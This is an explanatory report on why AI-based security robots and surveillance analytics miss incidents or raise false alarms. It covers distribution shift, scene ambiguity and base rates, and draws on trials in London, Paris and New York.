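| BDD100K | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.298 | 0.025 |
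| Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.402 |

The scores are average precision under stricter overlap rules, and they cover all the kinds of object that two collections share, not only people. Some collections are harder than others, so only scores in the same row can be compared fairly. On Cityscapes pictures, the detector trained on everyday scenes from COCO scored about half as high as the one trained on Cityscapes. On COCO pictures, the detector trained on Cityscapes scored 4% as high as the one trained on COCO.

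Training on a narrow setting seems to transfer much worse than training on a broad one. (The paper's discussion of the table swaps the training and test collections, but its abstract agrees with the table.) Different names for the same objects explain little of the difference, because matching labels more leniently raised no score by more than 0.036. The exact values are still somewhat suspect, because 0.025 is a surprisingly low score for a detector that has only moved from one set of street scenes to another.

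### A camera on a moving robot

Most of the street pictures come from cars, but a security robot's camera sits at a different height and tilts more. *Monocular Person Localization under Camera Ego-motion* (2025) reports that most learned software for locating a person relative to the camera is trained on KITTI, a driving dataset whose camera never pitches or rolls. The paper includes recordings from a four-legged robot that followed someone over a rough lawn for 354 metres. In such recordings, the standard deviation of the camera's pitch can reach about 15 degrees. A wheeled robot shakes less, but a K5 would tilt by 11 degrees on a 20% ramp, which its specification allows.

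The tilt matters because such software can use a person's position in the picture to judge distance. On level ground, feet lower in the picture are closer to the camera. When the robot drives onto a ramp, people's feet move up or down in the picture even if they are standing still.

Lidar data also change with the robot carrying the sensor. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares a car, a four-legged robot and a drone. Most points measured from the car lie a little below its high sensor, while those measured from the low four-legged robot lie closer to its sensor's height. A detector trained on data from cars learns the heights, relative to the sensor, at which a pedestrian's points usually appear, and these will be wrong on a small robot.

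*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a robot perception competition, found that modern systems can be very accurate on familiar data but become noticeably less reliable when the viewpoint, sensors or type of robot changes. Several such changes often occur together, and the organisers regard staying stable under all of them as a major open problem. A robot that moves from an indoor car park to a park faces a new background, weather and ground at once, so testing each change separately may not show how well it will work there.

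### Vision-language models in poor pictures

Vision-language models have trained on far more varied pictures than a detector that has seen only clear streets. They handle some kinds of image damage better than such a detector, but others surprisingly badly. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from four families with multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. On the more visual of its two tests, nine models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly when the pictures were unaltered.

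Severe darkening lowered these models' scores by 1.6 percentage points on average. A mild blur, like a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1 points, although it would hardly trouble a person. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from bending the picture slightly. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 kinds of damage did at full strength.

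This matters for robots because a video feed is often resized and compressed before it reaches a model. An engineer who tests the model on original camera files may get a better result than the client does. For the typical model, though, well over half of the mild changes lowered the score by no more than a point.

Darkness impairs vision models more when the image also contains camera noise. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) darkened 3,911 views of furnished rooms in five steps, with and without simulated sensor noise, and asked models simple questions such as whether the picture contained a cushion. All the models got worse as the light fell, and noise made the decline steeper. At the darkest level, with 1/512 of the original light, some did worse than a language model that guessed without seeing the picture.

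At that level, one open model missed 89% of the objects present when prompted about them, and wrongly reported only 5% of those absent. Like YOLO11m at night, it usually failed by missing objects. When prompted for an object's colour, it output "black" 88% of the time.

People also do badly with such pictures. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Park and colleagues compared human answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

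| Light left in the picture | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 1/16 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| About 1/180 | 66.8% | 50.7% |

The model surpassed the people in the dark, so darkness alone is no reason to prefer a guard watching a screen to the model. But a guard on site has eyes that adapt to the dark, and usually carries a torch.

A robot's vision model can score higher in light fog without being any better at seeing through it. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild damage to the images sometimes raised accuracy, because unstable wrong answers happened to flip to right ones. Such flips are probably rarer in ordinary use, since they chose questions on which the models reacted to damage.

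None of these tests used footage from a working security robot. *VLM-RobustBench* tested only open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones may do better. But Saxena and colleagues found that each model family had its own weaknesses regardless of size, so size alone is not enough.

### What the remedies buy

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied pictures, and variety seems to matter more than quantity. LLVIP is a large collection of night pictures from raised surveillance cameras, each paired with an infrared image. In *Descriptor* (2026), detectors trained on LLVIP did poorly on other collections, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them. A detector trained on a mixture of collections did best on each collection in the mixture. This result is useful for a client whose site resembles one of those collections, but it is weaker evidence about a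 site that resembles none.

Training data cannot include every situation a robot will meet. *HABIT* (2026) describes robot arms trained among people whose clothes and builds varied. New clothes then did little harm, but both collisions in one set of tests happened when two people moved at once, which the training data had never included.

Training on a specific problem works very well if engineers can name it in advance. Li and colleagues further trained a large image model on 336,000 pictures with the same six artificial distortions they used for testing. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures broken up into mosaics, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. On undamaged pictures, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this to show the task was solvable, and do not recommend it as a way to prepare for surprises.

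The loss of daytime performance can be larger. *MULTIAQUA* (2025) tests models that use several sensors to label every part of a scene on the water. Changes to the training raised night-time scores by more than 20 percentage points for all three models. One model also improved in daylight, but another got worse. An operator whose robot patrols around the clock needs both the day and night scores.

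Simulation produces pictures that nobody has to label by hand, because the program that draws a person also records where the person is, but real pictures are still needed. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) starts with a general detector that performed poorly on images from raised roadside cameras. The researchers trained it on simulated traffic and then on real roadside pictures, and the real pictures improved its detections. The study covers vehicles, which are easier to simulate convincingly than people in loose coats with umbrellas.

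Park and colleagues brightened dark pictures before passing them to the model. Accuracy rose in the two darkest conditions but fell in the three milder ones, so a robot would have to measure the light and brighten its pictures only when it is very dark.

Another option is to adapt the detector to the site. *StickFigure* (2026) describes a fixed camera that estimates people's poses and can be adapted using just one picture of the empty scene. Software pastes labelled people from older pictures onto this background and retrains the last layers of the network on the result, mixing in some of the original training pictures so that the network keeps what it learned earlier. Nobody has to film or label anyone on the site, and the camera's software runs no slower afterwards. But one picture captures the site in only one set of conditions, so a picture of a car park on a dry afternoon doesn't show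 how it looks with wet asphalt or headlights.

A moving robot makes this harder. *YUTELA* (2026) describes a system for spotting unusual events at four real sites, including a campus and a market, each with at least seven camera streams. The system treats each camera as a separate scene and adapts a model to it. A robot's few cameras pass through hundreds of scenes in an hour, so it would need either one model for the whole route or a way to switch between models, which would depend on tracking the robot's location.

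If the client is willing to label some local pictures, Ben-David and colleagues offer a rule for combining them with the larger general set. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\alpha\,\hat{\varepsilon}_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\varepsilon}_S(h)$$

where *α* is the weight of the local pictures. The best *α* depends on how many pictures there are of each kind and how far apart the two sets of conditions are. A few local pictures on their own would lead to overfitting, and the general set on its own ignores the site. In experiments on judging the sentiment of texts, a weight chosen between these extremes beat using either set alone, and also beat counting every example equally.

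Software can also adapt during the patrol without any labels, by treating its own confident answers as correct. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that errors can then build up. If the detector mistakes a statue for a person and learns from that answer, it will be more confident in the same mistake next time. Each adaptation also changes the detector slightly, so somebody should test it again before relying on it. With one robot per site, as in most of the American programmes, a single client has to bear the cost of that testing.

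### How far outside is "outside"?

Cummings attributes the failures to AI systems doing badly on inputs outside their training data. That explanation is precise for a narrow detector. Mahin and colleagues trained theirs only on images from clear days, so any night image is out of distribution, and the resulting drop in performance is easy to measure.

The phrase "outside the training data" is much less precise for a model that has seen billions of pictures from the web. Taken literally, it describes every new picture, because no two camera frames are identical, but taken loosely it describes almost none. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge web collection, and easily found pictures with the kinds of blur, noise and weather that ImageNet-C had used as unfamiliar conditions. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such conditions before.

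To get distortions that rarely occur on the web, Li and colleagues cut up photographs, covered them with shapes or replaced them with mosaics. They also measured how far each test lies from LAION by comparing the average features that another network extracts from the pictures. The distance was about 70 for their own test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measure indicates how unfamiliar a test is overall, but it depends on which network extracts the features and can't show how unfamiliar a single picture is.

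The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of these strange pictures, although they had almost certainly never seen anything like them. But the models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost up to 34 points on resampled pictures, a kind that was probably common in their training because the web is full of resized photographs.

Distribution shift is a circular explanation if the only evidence that a man in a park differed from the training data is that the robot missed him. To test the explanation, testers have to name a condition beforehand, such as rain after dark, and compare the detector's results with and without it. None of the reports on the American deployments gives such figures. Distribution shift may have made those robots miss people, but San Antonio's robot could not navigate a corridor or respond properly to a door alarm, and a better-trained person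 detector would not have fixed either problem.

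## Ambiguity: when the same scene can mean different things

Even a detector that never missed a person could not show why a man has stood beside a ticket machine for twenty minutes. He may be waiting for his daughter, or for a chance to steal from a traveller's open purse. A scene is ambiguous when the observations fit several interpretations that call for different responses. If the only question were whether he was waiting for his daughter or his wife, the scene would not be ambiguous, because a security guard would leave him alone either way.

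### Noise, loitering and ignorance

People often use "ambiguity" for other problems that need other remedies. If a picture of a station platform is so grainy that a black bag could be a shadow, the problem is noise, and adding a lamp or averaging several frames would help. If the detector labels a litter bin as a bag because its training pictures included no such bins, the problem is a gap in its training. The picture contains enough information to identify the bin, and training the detector on labelled pictures of such bins would fix the error.

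A scene with an unattended bag can be ambiguous even when the picture is sharp and the detector labels the bag correctly, because the picture would look the same whether the owner is buying a coffee or has left for good.

Vagueness is a fault in the rule. A ban on loitering may not specify how long someone can stand around, or whether waiting for a friend counts. A guard who knew everything about the man at the ticket machine, including his thoughts, might still be unsure whether he was loitering. More observation would not settle the question, so somebody has to decide what the rule covers. For a trial described below, London's transport authority set the limit at 15 minutes in the ticket hall. Software can apply that limit exactly, but timing someone's stay does not show why they are there.

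Some missing facts are easier to get than others:

| Scene | Missing fact | Waiting | Moving | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended bag | Whose it is, and whether they left it on purpose | The owner may return | May reveal an owner behind a pillar, but not what is in the bag | A bystander may claim it |
| Man running for a train | What happened just before, and what he intends | He boards, as a fleeing thief also would | A robot at walking pace can't keep up | He has no time to answer |
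| Person lying on a bench | Whether he is asleep or ill, and how he came to lie there | Dangerous if he is ill | A closer view may show breathing or an injury | An answer shows he is conscious |
| Door opened by someone without a visible badge | Whether they have permission | Little help | Another angle may show the badge | They can show it, or the lock's records may show whose card opened the door |

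The door is the easiest case because permission is usually on record somewhere. The running man is the hardest case for a robot at the scene, although earlier footage from another camera might show him snatching a phone. The person on the bench may not answer because he is wearing headphones, so his silence does not prove he is ill, but it is a good reason to send someone to check on him.

None of the three actions reveals an intention directly. A thief can say he is waiting for his daughter too.

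### Errors that training cannot remove

Let *p* be the probability that a response is needed, among all scenes that look exactly like the one in front of the camera. If the software raises an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability *p*. The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two. Averaged over all scenes *X*, the lowest possible error rate is

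$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(p(X),\,1-p(X)\big)\right]$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pictures of bags:

| What the camera shows | Pictures | Bags left behind | Best choice | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag with someone next to it | 600 | 1% | No alert | 6 |
| Bag alone, people further off | 300 | 20% | No alert | 60 |
| Bag alone in an empty hall | 100 | 60% | Alert | 40 |

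The software makes at least 106 errors, an error rate of 10.6%. Ten million more labelled pictures would help it estimate the three percentages more precisely and bring its error rate closer to 10.6%, but not below it.

A new observation can lower the limit. Suppose a robot drives around each of the 300 bags in the second row, of which 60 have been left behind and 240 have an owner nearby. From the new angle, the robot can see the owner of 220 bags. Of the remaining 80, 60 have been left behind, so the best choice is now to send an alert, which is wrong 20 times. The total falls from 106 errors to 66. An extra observation never raises the limit, because the software can always ignore it.

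The formula gives all errors equal weight. If missing a bag is nine times as bad as a useless alert, the software should raise an alert whenever *p* is above 10%. It then misses 6 bags instead of 66, but raises 280 useless alerts instead of 40.

Nobody knows the limit on a detector's accuracy in a real station. A high error rate alone doesn't show whether the scenes were ambiguous or the detector was bad, so evaluators have to examine the individual errors.

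### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested such software at Willesden Green, an Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. The trial used the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old, so it tested whether software could interpret scenes without the added problem of navigating a robot. TfL's end-of-trial report, *Smart Stations*, describes how the software sent alerts to station supervisors, who decided what to do.

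The planners began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11. The software raised over 44,000 alerts. More than 19,000 of them, about 55 a day, went to supervisors, and most of the rest concerned fare evasion. The counts include alerts from TfL's own rehearsals, so they overstate how many alerts passengers caused.

| What TfL worried about | What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk, including of suicide | Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
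| | Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| | Staying in a safeguarding area for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| Intruders | A person past a closed gate | Over 7,000 |
| Aggression | Raised arms | 66 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | The same | 644 |
| Abandoned bags | Unattended items | 76 |

Most of these triggers stand in for something a camera cannot record. TfL based some of the time limits on what people had done before suicide attempts on its network, so exceeding one is a good reason to check on someone. But a passenger who has just missed a train can also sit on a bench for ten minutes.

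TfL had wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it detected raised arms instead. No one reported workplace violence at the station during the trial, so none of the 66 alerts coincided with a reported attack on staff. O'Malley writes in *Test tube*, a magazine article on the trial, that people sometimes just raised their arms. More training data might have produced a better detector, but the cameras recorded no sound, and without sound a quarrel can look much like friends fooling about.

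A threatened employee who could not reach a radio could also raise their arms to alert the supervisor. The gesture is less ambiguous here because the staff have agreed beforehand what it means.

Other errors had less to do with ambiguity. The software flagged children as fare evaders because they followed a parent through the ticket gate, and these alerts peaked during school travel hours. It correctly detected two people passing through on one opening of the gate, but the rule was too broad. TfL then set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The software also failed to distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters, and TfL eventually turned off the triggers for scooters and bicycles. A person standing nearby could see the difference, so better cameras or more training might have helped.

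The litter detector was accurate, and still a nuisance. It found newspapers and paper cups all day until the staff had it turned off.

The intruder alerts at Willesden Green could correctly detect a person without establishing whether that person was allowed to be there. Whenever a train ended its journey at the station, its driver set off an alert by walking through the gate at the end of the platform, so TfL removed one gate from the system. The night supervisors asked for every trigger except people on the track to be turned off while the station was closed, because they already knew who was working there, information the software did not have.

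The same alert for a person on the floor also covered passengers who had fallen and needed help, people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, and people sleeping rough or begging at the entrance. TfL counts these alerts as a success because they led a supervisor to look at the picture. That is fair if the software only has to direct attention, but the alerts would be a poor basis for a robot that responded by itself.

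According to TfL's slides, staff acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received and marked only 1% as invalid. Alerts not marked invalid were not necessarily useful, since supervisors had a separate button for alerts that were correct but needed no action, and TfL does not publish how often they pressed it. The 1% figure is also hard to believe as a measure of detection errors, because the troublesome bicycle and scooter triggers alone produced more than 3% of the alerts that supervisors got. Over 300 alerts did lead to an announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line.

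A TfL spokesperson told O’Malley that the organisation was considering the design of a second phase.

### Paris and Cannes: sharp rules and loose ones

France ran a larger trial around the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators, including SNCF, the national railway, and RATP, which runs most of the Paris metro, to analyse camera images automatically at major events until March 2025. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), by the official Comité d’évaluation, compares the results by task.

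| Task | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Too many people in one place | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Entering a closed zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |
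| | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |

The first three tasks are clearly defined. For example, a person is either on the wrong side of a line or not. Whether an object is abandoned is less clear, because it depends on the owner, who may be out of view. The share of false alerts for abandoned objects was about three times as high as for closed zones.

The software was even worse at detecting people who had fallen. The committee explains that the software had trouble telling them from people who had lain down on purpose, which is a real ambiguity. But the version the Paris police tested also confused people with any object of similar size, so the police dropped it before the Games. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

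It would be easy to conclude that ambiguity explains the difference between the tasks. SNCF's breakdown of its 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics suggests that it explains only a small part:

| What set off the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Station furniture | 94 |
| Reflections, puddles and light | 35 |
| Other false alerts | 39 |
| Cleaning equipment, correctly detected but of no interest | 81 |
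| Objects worth checking | 21 |

The first two rows, which make up almost half the alerts, are recognition errors that training on pictures of the stations could reduce. The rule needs an exception for the buckets and brooms. At most 39 false alerts came from owners who were nearby but out of view. The number is probably lower, because the software also missed owners who were in the picture, for example when they were sitting down or wore clothes the colour of the wall. A person still had to check the 21 remaining objects, and ambiguity mattered most in those cases.

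The Comité d’évaluation discusses an alert about a suitcase that stands alone for a minute while its owner is just outside the picture. The suitcase hasn't been abandoned, but it looks that way on camera. The committee accepts that such an alert can be counted as correct, because an operator then checks it. Each organisation decided for itself which alerts were true or false, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

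The law barred the software from identifying people. It therefore missed some abandoned bags because it could not tell a suitcase's owner from a stranger who stopped beside it. More training would not have helped, because lawmakers had deliberately denied the software the information it needed to tell them apart.

The sharply defined tasks also produced errors. In a two-dimensional image, a passenger on the edge of a platform can appear to be on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software mistook branches moving in the wind, animals and insects for intruders. In the trial, the software did better in station and metro corridors than in open spaces, which supports the idea that confined places are easier, though the committee suggests that the position of the cameras may be the reason.

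Low rates of false alerts were partly due to the operators' settings. Some operators defined a dangerous crowd as more than five people per square metre, which seldom occurs. RATP set the speed threshold for a sudden crowd movement so high that the software raised no such alert during the Olympics. The operators also did not systematically count the events that the software missed. One of the committee's figures also looks wrong. The committee reports that over 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but that would require more correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics than the 660 it gives for all six events together.

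Correct alerts seldom led to any action either. During the Olympics, RATP received 1,569 correct alerts and passed 14 to its command post. At the Cannes film festival, everyone the software found in a closed zone was one of the venue's own security guards. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the committee watched the system detect two police patrols.

A precise rule therefore moves the ambiguity from the software to the operator, who must find out whether the person in the closed zone has permission to be there. RATP explains its 14 cases differently, saying that so many staff were on duty during the Games that they dealt with most problems themselves. Both explanations are probably true, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

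Cannes had the most alerts. The system raised 37,194 during the film festival. Operators handled 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go and look. For later events, the city raised the alert threshold and chose better-placed cameras. Police then went out once, to a Christmas market, where the weapon the system had detected was a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

One visit to the scene settled that question, which is the best argument for putting a camera on a robot. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police combined the software with drones to check alerts sooner. The Comité d'évaluation believes that this made the system more effective, but gives no figures. A ground robot would be slower than a drone and could not have told a blunt sword from a sharp one at a distance, but it could have shown the operator that the man was standing next to a stall full of prizes.

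### What France did next

Lawmakers found these results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, according to a summary by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Parliament reopened the experiment in February 2026, as Public Sénat's *JO 2030* reported. The next month, according to Public Sénat's *« L’IA, j’y crois beaucoup »*, the Paris police chief, Patrice Faure, conceded that the Olympic results had been mixed but asked for wider use of the system, including against street racing by motorcyclists.

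In May the Senate debated another extension. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* quotes the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, who objected that the system did not work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that it was only an aid for operators facing many screens.

Nuñez got his law on 18 August 2026. It extends the experiment until the end of 2030 and widens it to particularly exposed buildings and public places, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it, which the campaign group La Quadrature du Net regrets in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). But the Council limited each authorisation for a permanently threatened site to three months, renewable. The technology remains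 illegal outside the experiment. On 30 January 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled against the city of Nice, finding that no law allowed it to analyse its camera images systematically with algorithms.

The extension gives operators more time with the system, and the committee found that they got better at configuring it the longer they used it. The extension does not show that the software has improved. Operators can configure the system to exclude the brooms and the station furniture, but they can't configure it to find out where a suitcase's owner has gone.

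### Learning what is normal

Engineers can have a robot learn what people usually do and raise an alert when someone does something else, rather than give it a list of forbidden acts. The STRANDS security robot, which spent a month in a British office as a test of its navigation, also tried this. Hawes and colleagues report that it detected 42,850 walking paths during the 2015 deployment, averaging 2.44 metres in length.

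Every night the software selected some of the paths people had taken that day and described each by how it related to landmarks such as desks. The descriptions ignored small differences, so two slightly different paths to the same desk had nearly the same description. The software then grouped similar paths into clusters, some of people walking up to a desk and others of people leaving it. The next day, if someone's path was different enough from every cluster, the robot drove up to them and asked them to confirm their identity with its card reader.

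To reach people before they had gone, the robot had to match a path to a cluster early. The researchers tested how well it could do so from the first 20% of a path. That is only about half a metre of an average one, or less than a full step. They trained the software on more and more weeks of data and tested it on the week after the last:

| Training data | Paths | Clusters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
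|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 342 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 weeks | 511 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 weeks | 707 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 weeks | 811 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 1,016 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The published F1 scores are slightly lower than the F1 formula gives for the published precision and recall, probably because the researchers averaged over clusters. The score rose from 0.29 to 0.53, so more data clearly helped, even though the number of clusters also changed and the tests were not all equally hard.

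An F1 of 0.53 measures how well the software predicted which normal path someone had begun, not how often the robot found intruders. Even a perfect score would not show whether people on unusual paths were doing or planning anything wrong, and the paper does not report how many people the robot stopped or what those people were doing.

The difference between unusual and suspicious becomes clear if one writes down the odds that a path *x* belongs to someone who poses a threat:

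$$\frac{P(\text{threat}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{threat})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

A robot that watches an office for five weeks learns roughly how common each path is among harmless people, *P(x | harmless)*. It learns nothing about *P(x | threat)* unless thefts happen during those weeks and somebody labels them. Few harmless people walk along the skirting board, as a decorator might, but few thieves do either, so the two probabilities may be about equal, in which case the path is no evidence of a threat. Threats are also very rare at most sites.

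(In one of the 2015 STRANDS deployments, a decorator ended a run by switching the robot off. He was certainly a threat to the robot.)

The method also misses offenders who behave normally. An employee who steals a laptop can walk to the desk and back as he does every morning. If the robot stops him, he can present a valid card, because the reader checks only whether he has permission to be there, not what he intends to do. Checking permission is often enough in an office closed to the public, but everyone has permission to be in a park, so the same robot would have nothing useful to ask the people it flagged as unusual.

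### Guards make mistakes too

A robot should not have to do better than a human guard in a control room, who faces the same ambiguous scenes. The limit of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) applies to anyone who has only the camera picture, so the guard can't tell from it where the suitcase's owner is either. If he does better than the software, it is because he has information that the software lacks. He may remember that the cleaners come at six, or have seen the same man at the ticket machine every Friday.

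A guard on a platform can ask a question, hear the tone of the answer and look behind a pillar. A robot with a loudspeaker and a remote operator can do some of this, but more slowly.

Neither station trial measured how well people would have done the same job. That would have required people to watch all the footage and compare what they found with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation writes that operators rarely had the means to do this, although it had asked them several times to check samples. It also points out that SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. For most of these cameras, the choice is therefore between a detector that is wrong two times out of three and nobody watching.

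The trials show that people respond to alerts inconsistently. At Willesden Green, some supervisors used the system on every shift, while others acknowledged alerts days late or did not want to use it at all. The French operators disagreed about whether the software should mark on the screen what had triggered an alert. RATP would have liked this, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced. These examples show different habits and policies, but they don't measure how often two guards would judge the same scene differently.

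A client could cheaply measure how often scenes are ambiguous by having two guards separately judge whether each of a few hundred recorded alerts was worth a response. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the scenes, their average error rate is at least 10%, and it could be higher because they may also make the same mistakes. The client could then give both guards the missing facts, such as the footage from five minutes earlier and the list of people with permission. Any disagreements that disappear were due to ambiguity. If the guards know all the facts and still disagree about whether a man was loitering, the client should rewrite the rule before buying a robot to enforce it.

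## Rare incidents and false alarms

Most alerts can turn out to be useless even where the rule is clear and the guards have all the facts. Real incidents are rare, so a detector scans thousands of harmless people for every thief, and even a small error rate per person produces many false alarms.

### Three hundred false alarms for one real alert

In a hypothetical patrol, a robot passes 2,000 people each night, and about once every 30 nights one of them is doing something that needs a response. The detector raises an alert for 90% of these incidents and for 0.5% of harmless people (its false-positive rate).

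In 30 nights the robot passes 60,000 people. On average the detector raises 0.9 true alerts and about 300 false alarms. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability that an incident *I* is happening, given an alert *A*:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(A \mid I)\,P(I) + P(A \mid \text{no } I)\,P(\text{no } I)} = \frac{0.9 \times \frac{1}{60{,}000}}{0.9 \times \frac{1}{60{,}000} + 0.005 \times \frac{59{,}999}{60{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

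*P(I)* is the base rate, the share of examined cases in which the event occurs. The detector classifies 99.5% of people correctly, but only about one in 334 of its alerts is real. Software that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of people correctly, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well a detector finds real incidents.

| Detector | True alerts a month | False alarms a month | Share of alerts that are real |
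|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Finds every incident | 1.0 | 300 | 0.3% |
| False-positive rate ten times lower | 0.9 | 30 | 2.9% |
| False-positive rate a hundred times lower | 0.9 | 3 | 23% |

After a tenfold improvement, 33 out of 34 alerts are still false. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in 67,000 harmless people.

The base rate depends on the site. Suppose the same robot patrols a locked warehouse that has just as many incidents, but it passes two guards a night instead of 2,000 passengers. Over 100 nights it raises one false alarm and three true alerts, so three out of four alerts are real, even though the detector is no better. This is probably one of the main reasons security robots suit closed sites better than stations, and it would apply even if the station's lighting and layout never changed.

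Ten false alarms a night are bearable if an operator only has to glance at a picture, but they are a much bigger burden if each one sends a guard across the station. The operator can check the pictures first and send a guard only when he confirms an incident. If he confirms 95% of real incidents and 1% of false alarms, guards go out about four times a month, and roughly one trip in five is for a real incident. This assumes he judges the 300th picture as carefully as the first, after months in which almost every alert was false.

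### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors output a score, and engineers choose how high it must be to trigger an alert. According to *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025), a sensitive setting catches nearly all real events but also triggers many false alarms, while a strict one may miss some real events.

The best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a scene is a real incident, *C_M* the cost of missing one and *C_F* the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alert costs (1 − *p*)*C_F* on average, and staying silent costs *pC_M*. The alert is the cheaper choice when

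$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

In the hypothetical patrol, the average alert has only a 0.3% chance of being a real incident, so it is worth raising only if missing an incident does more than 333 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Suppose a missed incident costs $5,000, and checking an alert costs $1 if someone glances at a screen or $20 if a guard goes to look. The next table compares three settings of one detector at both checking costs.

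| Setting | Incidents found | False-positive rate | Monthly cost at $1 a check | Monthly cost at $20 a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | $3,050 | $60,050 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | $800 | $6,500 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.02% | $2,012 | $2,240 |
| Switched off | 0% | 0% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The middle setting is best when checks are cheap. If each check costs $20, that setting is worse than switching the detector off, and the client should instead accept a detector that misses four incidents in ten.

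The harm attributed to a missed incident should include only what a response would have prevented. If a thief needs three minutes and a guard needs ten to arrive, an alert prevents little of the loss, even if the stolen goods are valuable.

The formula also requires true probabilities, which a network's scores often are not. A network trained on pictures of which half show an incident may output a score of 99%. At a base rate of one in 60,000, that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%.

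### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried out AI weapon scanners made by Evolv, a Massachusetts company, at 20 subway stations over 30 days. The scanners resemble walk-through metal detectors and are not robots, but the trial is useful because the police published counts. City & State (2024), a New York politics magazine, got the figures two months after the trial, following several requests:

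| | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False positives | 118 (4.29%) |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

If the 12 knives were not counted among the 118 false positives, at most 12 of 130 alerts, or 9%, were for weapons. The true share may be lower. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. In their four-sentence statement, the police also did not disclose how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search.

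Mayor Adams had predicted that every turnstile would one day be able to detect a gun, CBS News reported. At the trial's false-positive rate, such turnstiles would raise about 43,000 false alarms per million riders. The Legal Aid Society called the programme "objectively a failure". It found no guns in those 30 days, but the figures can't show whether the scanners would have missed one, since perhaps nobody carried a gun through them.

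New York did not continue after its trial. LA Metro's *Weapons Detection Systems Pilot Findings* (2025), which surveyed trials in other cities, gives varying effectiveness and the difficulty of scaling up as the reasons.

LA Metro's trial of two walk-through systems had a false-positive rate of 30% to 50%, mostly because riders carried laptops, tablets and other large metal objects. Staff had chosen a sensitive setting to avoid missing the smallest guns. The second search took only about 15 seconds, which supports that choice, but LA Metro needed significantly more security staff to do the searches. LA Metro found no real weapon threats in the first trial.

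Weapons scanners in Baltimore's schools have a similar problem. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that Evolv scanners at 27 schools screen 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for about 30% of them, or some 4,200 a day. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

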